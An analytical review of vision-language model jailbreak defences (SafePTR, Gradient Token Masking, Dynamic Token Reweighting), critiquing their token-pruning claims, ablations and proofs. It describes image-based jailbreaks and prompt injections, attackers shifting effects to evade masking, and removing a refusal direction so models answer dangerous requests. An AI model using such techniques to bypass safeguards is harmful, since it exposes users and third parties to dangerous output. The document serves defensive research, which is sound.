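The separation in LLaVA could also reflect the topic of the requests. Undefended LLaVA answered 94% of FigStep's questions about physical harm and none of those asking for legal opinions or financial advice. The unsafe group would therefore contain many questions about violence, and the safe group many about law and money. Their hidden states would probably differ even if refusal had nothing to do with it. A better comparison would use safe and unsafe inputs on the same topic.

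Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deviation from the instruction does not by itself imply malicious intent, and claim only a statistical association. But their method also requires that the most distant tokens within an input be the ones responsible for the jailbreak, which does not follow even if inputs further from the instruction are more likely to be jailbreaks.

### How many tokens are 0.62%?

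The abstract states that "less than 1% tokens in early-middle layers" are responsible for unsafe behaviour. The shares above the threshold were as follows.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.62% | 0.56% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 0.93% | 0.81% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.66% | 1.25% |

The claim holds for two of the three models. For LLaVA, 0.62% of 576 visual tokens would be about four, so the harmful content would be remarkably localised.

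But that is not what the figure means. A diagram in the paper shows how the researchers calculated it. They flagged 6.5% of the tokens at layer 7, 13.4% at layer 8 and none in the other 30 layers, and then averaged over all 32:

$$\frac{6.5\% + 13.4\%}{32} \approx 0.62\%$$

If these are shares of the visual tokens, the method flagged about 37 tokens at layer 7 and 77 at layer 8. The same conversion gives LLaVA about 9% per vulnerable layer on FigStep, rather than 0.56%. The zeros in other layers may only reflect where the researchers measured, because they describe computing the distances within the most vulnerable layers. If they counted tokens in only two layers, dividing by 32 makes the share look 16 times smaller than it was.

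The flagged tokens cover a sizeable part of the image. By comparison, the everyday objects that Schaumlöffel and colleagues overwrote took up about 8% of LLaVA's tokens on average. The flagged tokens are still a minority, so pruning them might leave most of the picture usable. But a defence that removes 60 tokens is much more likely to remove something useful than one that removes four.

### Prune, then put back

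The threshold served only for the analysis. Since distances vary between inputs and between models, SafePTR itself prunes a fixed share of the tokens, whatever their scores. In LLaVA it works like this:

1. SafePTR adds a safety instruction to the input. It begins "Please answer this question safely and accurately" and tells the model to apologise if the content is harmful. All tokens go through layers 0 to 6 as usual.
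2. SafePTR compares each visual token with the instruction's hidden states and removes the 10% that are least similar, which is about 58 of 576. It ranks the tokens of the user's request separately and removes 10% of those too, or 4 in a request of 40. The separate rankings are necessary because image tokens and text tokens lie at different distances from a sentence to begin with.
3. The remaining tokens go through layers 7 and 8.
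4. Meanwhile, a full copy of the sequence goes through the same two layers with nothing removed.
5. SafePTR merges the two branches, and the complete sequence continues from layer 9.

Let $I_p$ be the set of pruned positions, $\hat h_i$ the hidden states in the pruned branch and $h_i$ those in the full copy. The merged state after layer 8 is then

$$\tilde h_i^{8} = \begin{cases} \hat h_i^{8} & \text{if } i \notin I_p \\ h_i^{8} & \text{if } i \in I_p \end{cases}$$

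(The published formula has the two cases the other way round. This must be a slip, since the pruned branch holds no hidden states for the tokens in $I_p$.)

Chen and colleagues call the last step "benign feature restoration" and describe it as selective, but the formula restores every pruned token, including those with the worst scores, because the kept and pruned positions together make up the whole sequence. Each token returns with its hidden state from the full copy, where it could attend to everything before it.

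SafePTR therefore creates a two-layer gap in which other tokens cannot attend to the harmful ones, but it does not really remove them from the model's input. If it prunes the tokens covering a pistol, the user's text can still attend to the pistol from layer 9 on. That is early enough to matter, because LLaVA's visual tokens still contribute a little until about layer 16. So if SafePTR works, it cannot be because no information about the pistol reaches the model.

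### Safety and utility on three models

The table compares the models with no defense, with AdaShield, and with SafePTR. Results for the first three tests are attack success rates in percent, and results for the last two are utility scores. The MME score covers only perception.

| Test | Model | No defence | AdaShield | SafePTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0 | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 53.4 | 30.6 | 3.6 |
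| | DeepSeek-VL2 | 54.4 | 51.8 | 0.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 1.3 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 44.7 | 41.0 | 8.0 |
| | DeepSeek-VL2 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 3.5 |
| JailBreakV-28K | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.7 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 6.5 |
| | DeepSeek-VL2 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| MM-Vet | LLaVA-1.5 | 30.3 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| | DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
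| MME | LLaVA-1.5 | 1503.6 | 1521.1 | 1538.1 |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 741.6 | 474.8 | 796.1 |
| | DeepSeek-VL2 | 1540.0 | 1439.7 | 1541.0 |

SafePTR greatly reduced attack success on every model and test set. Another defence, Immune, came close to SafePTR's results on LLaVA, with attack success rates of 4.2% on FigStep, 3.5% on MM-SafetyBench and 2.1% on JailBreakV-28K, but unlike SafePTR it needs training data. None of the test sets contains images with pixel changes computed to steer the model, so the results do not cover tokens made harmful by perturbation.

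The utility scores show no general damage, though the gains are too small to take seriously. Two points on MM-Vet are worth about four questions. On MME, LLaVA gained 34.5 points, and 25 of those came from the subtask on reading text. DeepSeek-VL2 is a reason for caution about reading. Its total on MM-Vet rose, but its score on the questions that involve reading fell from 56.7 to 49.9. Of the three models it had by far the best reading score on MM-Vet, so it had the most to lose. (Its reading score on MME stayed at 162.5.)

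Some text attacks in JailBreakV-28K come with a blank image, which makes their results a useful accidental control. SafePTR reduced the success of these attacks on LLaVA.

| Text attack, with a blank image | No defence | SafePTR |
|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| Persuasive | 30.9% | 0% |
| Logic-driven | 60.8% | 0% |

A blank image contains nothing dangerous, so the improvement cannot come from removing dangerous visual content. It must come from the pruned text tokens, the safety instruction, or some general disturbance of the two layers. Any of these could also contribute when the image does contain something dangerous. Chen and colleagues report no test that prunes only the visual tokens, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from pruning them.

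### From 14 tokens to 29

The researchers also varied the share of tokens that SafePTR prunes in LLaVA. The token counts below assume 576 visual tokens and a 40-token request, with each set ranked once.

| Share pruned | Visual tokens | Text tokens | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1503.6 |
| 2.5% | 14 | 1 | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 | 1510.9 |
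| 5% | 29 | 2 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 | 1523.9 |
| 10% | 58 | 4 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 | 1538.1 |
| 40% | 230 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 | 1401.8 |
| 80% | 461 | 32 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 | 1317.9 |

If fewer than 1% of the tokens, at most five visual ones, were responsible and had the highest scores, pruning 14 would remove them all and should stop most attacks. But about four in ten attacks still succeeded, and the success rate fell sharply only when SafePTR pruned about 15 more tokens. The ablation therefore contradicts the "less than 1%" claim, if that claim is about tokens in an image, and fits the per-layer shares of 6.5% and 13.4% much better.

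The sudden drop between 2.5% and 5% has several possible explanations. Several tokens may carry the attack's effect redundantly, as with the two identity cards, so that removing half of them changes little and removing the rest causes the drop. Or the 14 most distant tokens may be irrelevant, with the important ones just after them in the ranking. The drop could also have nothing to do with the image. In a short request, pruning 5% instead of 2.5% removes two words or word pieces instead of one, and the second could be the one that makes the request dangerous.

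Two simple experiments would help separate these explanations. One would prune the visual tokens ranked 15th to 29th and leave the first 14 in place. If the attacks stop, the top-ranked tokens were not needed for them. The other would prune visual and text tokens in separate runs.

The lower half of the table shows that good utility is weak evidence of accurate pruning. With 40% of its tokens missing for two layers, LLaVA lost about 100 points on MME but still scored 31.1 on MM-Vet, slightly above the undefended model. It can work without a large part of the image for two layers if that part is restored afterwards, so keeping its scores when 10% of tokens are pruned doesn't show that SafePTR picked the right 10%.

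### Does the score measure harm?

A token can be far from a sentence about answering safely for many reasons other than harm. Suppose that, in the photograph of the workbench, the cosine similarity to the instruction is 0.12 for a token over the pistol, 0.10 for one over the identity card and 0.03 for one over the bare wall. Their distance scores would be 0.88, 0.90 and 0.97, so SafePTR would prune the wall first. A token about danger might even score low, because the instruction mentions harmful content.

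The background tokens the method flagged in the violent scene from MM-SafetyBench suggest that something like this happens. Chen and colleagues propose that such background cues disrupt the overall structure of the input and weaken the model's safeguards. They also suggest that the small share of harmful tokens may be related to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain.

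If attention sinks are involved, they are a problem for the score. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that LLaVA-type models give high attention weights to certain visual tokens unrelated to the word being processed. These tokens stay in the same places whatever the word, and a few dimensions of their hidden states have extremely large values. Fan and colleagues found that, after layer 2, the hidden states of such tokens point in almost the same direction as that of the beginning-of-sequence token. The resemblance persists in later layers, so it should still be there at layers 7 and 8.

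A vector dominated by a few extreme values is likely to have a low cosine similarity to any ordinary sentence, whether or not the sentence is about safety. Sinks might therefore rank near the top for every image, and so might the dead tokens. Fan and colleagues found that dead tokens were far from the text embeddings whatever the image showed, although they measured this at the input rather than at layer 7.

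This would explain two results of the ablation. If the 14 most distant tokens are mostly sinks and dead tokens, pruning them should do little to stop attacks or hurt utility. At 2.5% pruning, attacks mostly still worked and both utility scores rose slightly. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has checked whether the flagged tokens are sinks, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could compute the score on harmless photographs and see whether it picks out the same positions. They could also replace the safety instruction with an unrelated sentence, and if the ranking hardly changes, the score has little to do with safety.

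SafePTR always prunes the same share of tokens, so even in a harmless photograph, such as a picture of a birthday cake, it treats 58 visual tokens as harmful. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation. It seems to do little damage in practice because the tokens come back two layers later.

A later paper that shares four of the SafePTR authors also treats distance alone as insufficient. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, argue that a token contributes to a jailbreak only if it has malicious content and also receives substantial attention. They multiply the distance by the average attention weight that the token receives from the text:

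$$\text{score}_i = \Big(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_{ti}\Big)\,\big(1 - \cos(v_i, v_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of text tokens in the instruction, $v_i$ is the visual token and $v_{\text{safe}}$ is a vector for the safety sentence. The new factor lowers the score of dead tokens, which receive little attention, but it could raise the score of attention sinks, which by definition receive a lot. The second factor still measures how different a token is from the safety sentence, so the basic problem remains.

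The most important missing comparison is with random pruning. Chen and colleagues don't test whether attacks would still fail if SafePTR pruned a random 10% of the visual and text tokens in layers 7 and 8, restored them, and kept everything else the same. The main text reports no such control, and the appendices it refers to are missing from the version posted in July 2025. The closest substitute is a test by Wang and colleagues, who deleted 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens at random and found almost the same attack success rate as before, 52.73% against 54.01%.

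That is some evidence for SafePTR, because it suggests that losing visual tokens does not alone stop jailbreaks. But SafePTR also changes the request's text and adds a safety instruction, while random deletion of visual tokens does neither. The difference between the two results could come from either of those changes or from SafePTR's choice of visual tokens.

### The instruction stays in the input

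SafePTR needs the safety instruction as a reference point, but the instruction is also an instruction. In simplified form, the paper's formula for the vulnerable layers is

$$[H_{\text{img}}, H_{\text{req}}, H_{\text{safe}}]^{l+1} = \text{Layer}_l\big([\text{prune}(H_{\text{img}}),\ \text{prune}(H_{\text{req}}),\ H_{\text{safe}}]^{l}\big)$$

where the three blocks are the hidden states of the image, the user's request and the safety instruction. The instruction's hidden states go through the layers together with the rest, and they are still there in the formula for the layer after restoration. As written, then, the model can attend to a sentence telling it to apologise if the content is harmful. That alone could lower the attack success rate.

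On LLaVA, AdaShield, which uses a safety prompt and prunes nothing, achieved about three quarters of SafePTR's reduction in attack success rate on each of the three test sets. On DeepSeek-VL2, it hardly changed the averages for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The MM-SafetyBench average combines different results for different types of image. For illegal activity, AdaShield cut DeepSeek-VL2's success rate with generated pictures from 83.6% to 16.3%, but the rate with images of written phrases rose from 74.4% to 92.8%. SafePTR reduced these rates to 0% and 11.2%. A safety prompt is therefore a plausible explanation for much of SafePTR's effect on LLaVA but a poor one for its effect on DeepSeek-VL2, although AdaShield's wording differs from SafePTR's.

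The ablation on the share of pruned tokens puts a tighter limit on the instruction's effect. Its 0% row doesn't help, because all four numbers match those of the undefended model, which suggests that the researchers left the instruction out. But the 2.5% row must include the instruction if the formula is accurate, and there the instruction and pruning together lowered the success rate by only 11.6 points on FigStep and 8.7 on MM-SafetyBench. At 5%, with the same instruction, the rate fell to about 4%. So the instruction can hardly be the whole explanation even for LLaVA, unless pruning the first 14 visual tokens made the model less safe and masked the instruction's effect.

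The instruction and the pruning may still depend on each other. When tokens are pruned, the remaining tokens receive their share of attention, and SafePTR never prunes the instruction, so the instruction's share can only rise. By token count, the increase is tiny. A 20-token instruction makes up 3.1% of a 636-token sequence, and 3.5% after SafePTR prunes a tenth of the other tokens. The increase in attention could be much larger if the pruned tokens are attention sinks, although the freed attention would be split among all the remaining tokens, including sinks in the text.

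The position of the instruction causes another difficulty. The formula puts it after the image and the request. If the input sequence has the same order, the causal mask lets the instruction attend to both, so by layer 7 its hidden states contain information about them. The reference point then changes with the input, and a token's distance from it depends partly on how much information the instruction has taken in from that token.

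Both problems are avoidable. Wang and colleagues feed the safety sentence through the model once, on its own, then store the hidden states from each layer and reuse them for every input. With a stored vector, SafePTR could rank tokens without showing the model any instruction. Comparing a run that uses the stored vector and pruning with one that uses the instruction and no pruning would show how much pruning and the instruction each contribute.

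### Why putting tokens back makes the model safer

Chen and colleagues tested pruning with and without restoration on LLaVA.

| Version | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1503.6 |
| Pruning only | 3.8% | 3.1% | 24.5 | 1428.1 |
| Pruning and restoration | 1.6% | 1.3% | 32.3 | 1538.1 |

The middle row is the paper's closest test of whether harmful tokens can be permanently removed without losing the image. They cannot, at least with this method of choosing them. Without restoration, the MM-Vet score fell by 5.8 points, equivalent to about 13 questions, and the MME score fell by 75 points. The tokens that SafePTR classifies as harmful therefore include some that the model needs for harmless questions.

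It is less clear whether those are visual tokens. When Wang and colleagues removed three quarters of the visual tokens at random, average utility over four benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points, from 64.46 to 63.02. The benchmarks differ, but it would be odd for a tenth of the visual tokens to matter so much more than three quarters of them. SafePTR's ranking may happen to find unusually valuable visual tokens, but it seems more likely that most of the loss comes from the missing tenth of the question, since losing one word can change a question's meaning completely.

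The safety figures are stranger, because attack success fell further on both test sets when the pruned tokens were put back. If those tokens caused the jailbreaks, restoring them should make the model less safe, or at best leave it as it was. On FigStep's 500 questions, harmful answers fell from 19 to 8. That is a small difference, but the fall on MM-SafetyBench makes chance a less likely explanation.

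One possible reason is that a model refuses more reliably when it has the full image and request. With part of them missing, a dangerous question may look harmless, and the model may answer it. Once the tokens are restored, the model can recognise the danger and apply the safety instruction. On this account, some of the pruned tokens help the model to refuse, and a defence that deleted them permanently would make refusal less reliable.

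Restoration may also bring the hidden states closer to what the later layers normally receive. LLaVA was not trained on sequences with a tenth of the tokens missing, and its tendency to refuse may depend on complete requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that restored harmless background tokens can also draw attention away from harmful ones. Since SafePTR restores everything it pruned, all three mechanisms could contribute.

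None of these accounts explains why the two-layer gap still has an effect after the tokens return. Chen and colleagues argue that the later layers are less susceptible to attack and mainly combine the image with the text and refine the language. Another possibility is that whether LLaVA complies is largely determined around layers 7 and 8, so tokens that return afterwards can no longer change that but can still help with the details of an answer. Measuring each input's position along the refusal direction before, during and after the gap would test this. If this explanation is right, the position should shift towards refusal during the gap and stay there after the tokens return.

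## Where does the effect of an adversarially perturbed image sit?

The attacks on SafePTR relied on what the image showed or what the text asked, not on computed pixel changes. When the harm comes from such changes, no part of the picture looks harmful, so nobody can outline the harmful region. The most direct evidence on where the effect sits comes from *Localize and Neutralize* (ICML 2026). Its defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), sets about 5% of the visual tokens to zero, which stops nearly all the attacks in most of the tests. These attacks therefore seem to depend on a small part of the token sequence. But GTM picks tokens for their influence on the answer, and harmless pictures have influential tokens too.

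Most of the attacks in the paper are prompt injections, which make a model pursue the attacker's aim instead of the user's request. One perturbed picture led Phi-3-Vision to produce a sentence about a lonely teddy bear when asked about food on a table. For these attacks, the success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, whether or not that output is dangerous.

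### Zeroing one run of tokens at a time

The researchers started with a perturbed image that makes Qwen2-VL-7B output a particular string whatever the user asks. They replaced a run of $w$ consecutive visual tokens, starting at position $j$, with zero vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i < j+w \\ e_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They gave this sequence to the language model, measured the attack success rate, and moved the window along. They also varied $w$. The attack worked about as well as before at most positions, but the success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow intervals.

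Every window of a given length removes the same number of tokens and inserts the same unnatural zeros, so neither can explain why only some windows stop the attack. This is good evidence that the attack depends on the tokens in those windows.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the critical tokens are a substructure "capable of maintaining full performance" by itself. The experiment doesn't test this, because it never uses the critical tokens on their own. The flat stretches of the curve show only that the attack still works when any one window there is removed. If two distant groups of tokens each carried the effect, both would look irrelevant, because removing one would leave the other in place.

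The published curves cover three perturbed images, all on Qwen2-VL. Two force the model to output a fixed string, one through changes across the whole picture and the other through a 100-pixel patch. The third is a jailbreak. For the fixed strings, only an exact match counts as success, so a mask that changed a single character of the output would appear to stop the attack completely. The number of dips in a curve is also hard to interpret, because visual tokens usually run row by row and one compact critical region several rows high could produce several dips.

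### A score that does not need the attacker's target

A defender can't try every window, because they don't know what output the attacker wants and so can't tell when the attack has stopped. GTM instead uses the gradient of a quantity with respect to a token, which measures how much the quantity would change if the token changed slightly. Ideally, the quantity would be the probability of the attacker's whole output, but computing that also requires knowing the output.

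A cheap substitute is the probability of the first word that the model is about to produce. This fails when the first word would have been the same anyway, for example when both the normal answer and the attacker's output begin with "I". Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of word $k$, $z_k$ its score before the softmax, and $\tau$ the predicted word. Then

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi_\tau = (1-\pi_\tau)\Big(\nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_{k \ne \tau} \frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_\tau}\,\nabla_{e_j} z_k\Big)$$

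If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.99, the gradient is multiplied by 0.01 and almost vanishes. The remaining gradient reflects the choice of "I", which the model would also have produced from the clean image. The visual tokens that influence the rest of the sentence may not stand out at all.

The paper proves that, in this situation, the gradient equals the clean image's gradient plus a term on the order of the perturbation's size. It concludes that the clean image's gradient hides the attack, but this doesn't strictly follow, because near-certainty about the first word makes that gradient tiny too. The experiments do show that the first-word score fails, however.

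GTM therefore looks at $h_1$, the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word. The score of visual token $j$ is the gradient of that vector's length:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2$$

A token scores high if a slight change to it would noticeably change the length of $h_1$. GTM runs the model as far as $h_1$, computes all the scores in one backward pass, and zeroes the highest-scoring 5% of tokens, about 29 of LLaVA's 576. The model then answers from the masked sequence. A response takes 3.50 seconds on average with the defence and 3.28 without it.

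Unlike SafePTR, GTM masks the tokens before the language model's first layer and never restores them.

### What the ranking theorem assumes

The researchers also prove that GTM ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the ideal gradient would. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the negative log-probability of the attacker's whole output. The theorem states that, for some constant $C$ shared by all tokens,

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \mathcal{L} \rVert_2 = C \cdot s_j + O(\epsilon)$$

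where $\epsilon$ bounds how far the perturbation moves the visual tokens. The main text names two assumptions: the attack succeeds even though the first word stays the same, and the model behaves almost linearly for small changes around the perturbed image.

The proof in the appendix needs a much stronger assumption, that $g \approx \lambda h_1$, where $g$ is the direction in which a change to $h_1$ would most affect the later words of the attacker's output. The ideal gradient depends on how each token moves $h_1$ along $g$, while GTM's score depends on how each token moves $h_1$ along $h_1$ itself. If these directions are the same, the two rankings of tokens agree almost by definition, but the proof gives no reason to expect the directions to match when $h_1$ has thousands of dimensions.

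The proof also assumes that the later words depend on the image mainly through $h_1$, but in a standard transformer they attend directly to the image tokens and to earlier-layer states at the position of $h_1$. The final state is used only to choose the first word, which is the same with or without the attack. The bound $\epsilon$ also need not be small, since some of the test images were perturbed with no limit on the pixel changes. The theorem is therefore a weak guarantee, and the evidence for GTM is its experimental results.

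### Results with 5% of the tokens masked

The researchers used three main kinds of attack. VMA tailors an image to one request and has five goals, including leaking private data and making the model refuse harmless questions. ImgHijack produces images that work with many requests. The jailbreak images are meant to make the model answer dangerous requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. A range means the researchers tried several limits on how much each pixel could change.

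| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL-7B, average | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision, average | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, average | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| ImgHijack, fixed string, whole image | 100 | 0.0–5.5 |
| ImgHijack, fixed string, moving 320-pixel patch | 48.2 | 13.6 |
| Jailbreak images | 68.2–97.3 | 0.0–0.9 |
| BAP, perturbed image with attacking text | 30.9 | 20.9 |
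| UMK, perturbed image with attacking text | 98.2 | 24.6 |
| JPS, perturbed image with attacking text | 99.1 | 10.0 |

Masking one token in twenty stops most attacks that work through the image alone. The moving patch is the clearest exception, since more than a quarter of its successful attacks still work after masking. An attack that has to work wherever the patch lands may rely less on particular positions, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The last three rows are less informative about visual tokens because GTM doesn't change the text, so the attacking text may account for some of the remaining harm.

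The results are also weaker when the first word is the same with and without the attack. In these cases, attacks still succeeded 30.9% of the time after masking by the first-word gradient. Masking by GTM's score, which was designed for these cases, did only slightly better, at 24.6%. When the first words differed, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with either method. These percentages are all multiples of 1/110, so GTM's advantage probably amounts to seven attempts.

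GTM, the hidden-state score, did better than the first-word gradient in a later test on Qwen2-VL with two recent jailbreaks that steer how the answer begins. GTM reduced UltraBreak's success rate from 71.5% to 7.9%, while the gradient reduced it to 13.1%. For JPS, the rate fell from 97.7% to 20.2% with GTM and to 31.5% with the gradient. GTM therefore seems to be the better of the two, although about a fifth of JPS attacks still succeed against it.

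### Why changes to every pixel might depend on a few tokens

A perturbation across the whole image probably changes most of its tokens. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared how an image classifier processes clean and perturbed images. In the first three layers, the perturbation affected only a small share of neurons, but by the last layers a substantial portion of the patch vectors had diverged from their clean versions. If the same happens in the encoders of vision-language models, the attack changes many tokens, but the model's answer depends on only a few of those changes.

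The softmax in attention could produce this imbalance because it exponentiates the attention scores. If 576 visual tokens have equal scores and the text attends only to them, each receives 0.17% of the attention. Raising one token's score by 7 gives that token about 66%. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) showed that in image classifiers, an attacker can draw the attention of all the other tokens to a single one, and that a patch covering 0.5% of the image could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero.

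Something similar happens in models that control robots. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a computed patch drew the attention of the instruction's words away from the relevant objects, while a random patch hardly changed it. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that in classifiers, tokens under a computed patch also have unusual statistics, which a defence can use to find them. But a patch is local, so these results give little evidence about changes spread over the whole picture.

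Attention sinks may explain how widespread changes end up acting through a few positions. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites work in which perturbed images created extra sinks in multimodal models. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 models and found that in ten of them, a few image tokens, mostly in the background, develop activations thousands of times larger than normal and usually become sinks. Changing each pixel value by at most 1 part in 255 was enough to create or remove these spikes in nine of the ten.

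The pixels of such a token can be ordinary. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) found that a CLIP patch's surroundings strongly affect whether it becomes an outlier. In the photograph of the workbench, changes across the whole image could therefore act through a token on the bare wall. Sinks can't be the whole explanation, though, since the other 15 models had no such spikes. Nobody has checked whether the tokens that GTM masks are sinks.

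Attackers who know about GTM can shift part of the effect to other tokens, so the concentration is not a fixed property of perturbed images.

### Evidence that complicates the sparse picture

*Hidden Tail* (2025) describes perturbed images that make a model generate text without stopping, and the attention maps for these images show attention spread over the whole picture. This suggests that a search for a few strongly attended tokens would fail for some attacks, although the maps don't show which tokens the attack depends on.

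Equally disturbed tokens can also have different consequences. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed 200 photographs to push Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards mentioning a coconut. They used the logit lens to track the word's rank in a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. At the input to the language model, the word rose by an average of 5,724 places in the images where the attack had some success, and by 3,619 in a sample of those that resisted it. By the last layer, it was still 3,754 places above its rank for the clean images in the first group, but 1,580 places below it in the second. The two groups separated around layers 15 to 18 of 28.

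On this evidence, whether the attack succeeds depends heavily on the language model's later layers. That favours GTM's approach over one that only looks for unusual visual tokens, since GTM's gradient passes through the whole language model. But the results are correlations from one model and one target word. In another measurement, the target word's rank after "A" was exactly 3,488 for every image, clean or perturbed, which could mean that the image wasn't reaching the model in that test.

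GTM's main results also lack a comparison with masking a random 5% of the tokens. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison at a coarser scale, dividing each image into 16 squares and blacking out the three least related to the user's text. On a set of perturbed jailbreak images, LLaVA-1.5-13B withstood 40.4% of attacks without a defence, 60.1% with these squares masked and 58.6% with three random squares masked. Relevance to the text therefore barely helped to locate the effect, but it did help to preserve utility. Accuracy on a benchmark of visual questions fell from 64.3% to 62.7% with the least relevant squares masked, and to 59.3% with random squares masked.

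The random result is still compatible with a sparse effect. Random masking stopped about 31% of the attacks that had worked. If each attack depended on one square, three random squares would include it 19% of the time, and if it depended on two and needed both, they would include at least one 35% of the time. The observed figure lies between the two. (This is only a rough comparison, because a black square also changes the tokens around it through the encoder.)

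In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) got an improvement from almost the opposite choice, pruning the tokens that receive the *least* attention from the text. On perturbed images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 90–93% to 97–99%. But the attacker had computed these images for the older Qwen2-VL, and the attack mostly failed on the newer model even without pruning, so this is weak evidence against GTM's account.

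### Malicious tokens or influential ones?

GTM's score does not account for harm, an attacker or a clean version of the image. In a perturbed image, the tokens with the most influence on the answer may well be those that carry the attack. In a clean image, they are probably tokens the answer depends on, and GTM zeroes 5% of those too.

The utility results support this. The main text of *Localize and Neutralize* reports "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, but an appendix table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's score falling from 62.3 to 56.8, equivalent to about 12 of the 218 questions. On HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in very large photographs, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. If Qwen2-VL has as many empty tokens as Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA, a random 5% of its tokens would include many empty ones, so these losses suggest that GTM picks unusually useful tokens.

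Those losses are smaller than the damage from some other defences. DiffPure, which cleans the whole picture with an image-generating model, stopped every VMA attack but also distorted text in the picture. When asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, the vision-language model answered $233.98 after DiffPure and the correct $249.98 after GTM.

A defence could avoid most of its performance loss on clean images by first checking whether it is needed. *AVERT* (2026) checks the model's answer and leaves it unchanged unless the check blocks it. GTM has no such check. Its scores could serve as a warning sign, though large scores would not prove an attack, because a small object that determines the answer could also produce them. Unusual activations are no more reliable as a sign. When Ngnawé and colleagues created or removed activation spikes, the models' yes/no answers stayed the same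 in 93% to 100% of attempts.

GTM's results on perturbed images are weak evidence that it would work when the image's content is itself harmful. A computed perturbation can be fragile, so removing a few tokens may break it. Objects are much more robust, and the highest-gradient tokens did not locate them well in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' tests. The average object in those tests also covered about 8% of the tokens, which would be more than GTM removes in total. If the pistol on the workbench were that large, GTM couldn't remove all of it even with a perfect ranking.

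A short written instruction could fit within the budget, and its tokens may well strongly influence the answer. But the tokens for a price on a menu would also strongly influence the answer when someone asks what a dish costs, so strong influence alone doesn't show that a token is harmful.

Masking influential tokens could also remove the content that leads a model to refuse. Gu and colleagues tested this with unperturbed images containing written dangerous requests. When they pruned the tokens that received the most attention from the text, Qwen2.5-VL refused much less often. The model may have been unable to read the request, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers.

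## Which visual tokens weaken a model's tendency to refuse?

GTM's score measures how strongly a token influences the answer, but not whether the token pushes the model towards refusing or complying. Other researchers have tried to measure that push. They think an image is dangerous because it moves the model's hidden state away from refusal, whatever the image shows. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to single tokens. Its defence, Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR), scales down the visual tokens that seem to weaken refusal. DTR stopped most attacks in the paper's tests, but in one example it barely scaled down the tokens showing a bomb.

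### The refusal direction

The basic tool comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of text models. It compares the last token's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Removing the part of every hidden state along this direction made chat models answer dangerous requests they normally refused, and adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests.

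A small example shows how an image could interfere. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (0, 4) for harmful prompts and (3, 0) for harmless ones. Then $r$ = (−3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ = (−0.6, 0.8). The refusal score is the dot product of a hidden state with $\hat r$, which is 3.2 for the harmful average and −1.8 for the harmless one.

A dangerous text-only request might produce the state (1, 4), which scores −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6. Adding an image might move the state to (4, 3), which scores −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. This score is closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one, so the model may now answer. The drop of 2.6 is the *safety-relevant shift*.

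A defence could undo just this part of the movement by adding 2.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) to the state. The new state is (2.44, 5.08), and its score is 2.6 again. It still differs from the text-only state by (1.44, 1.08), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction and could carry information about the picture.

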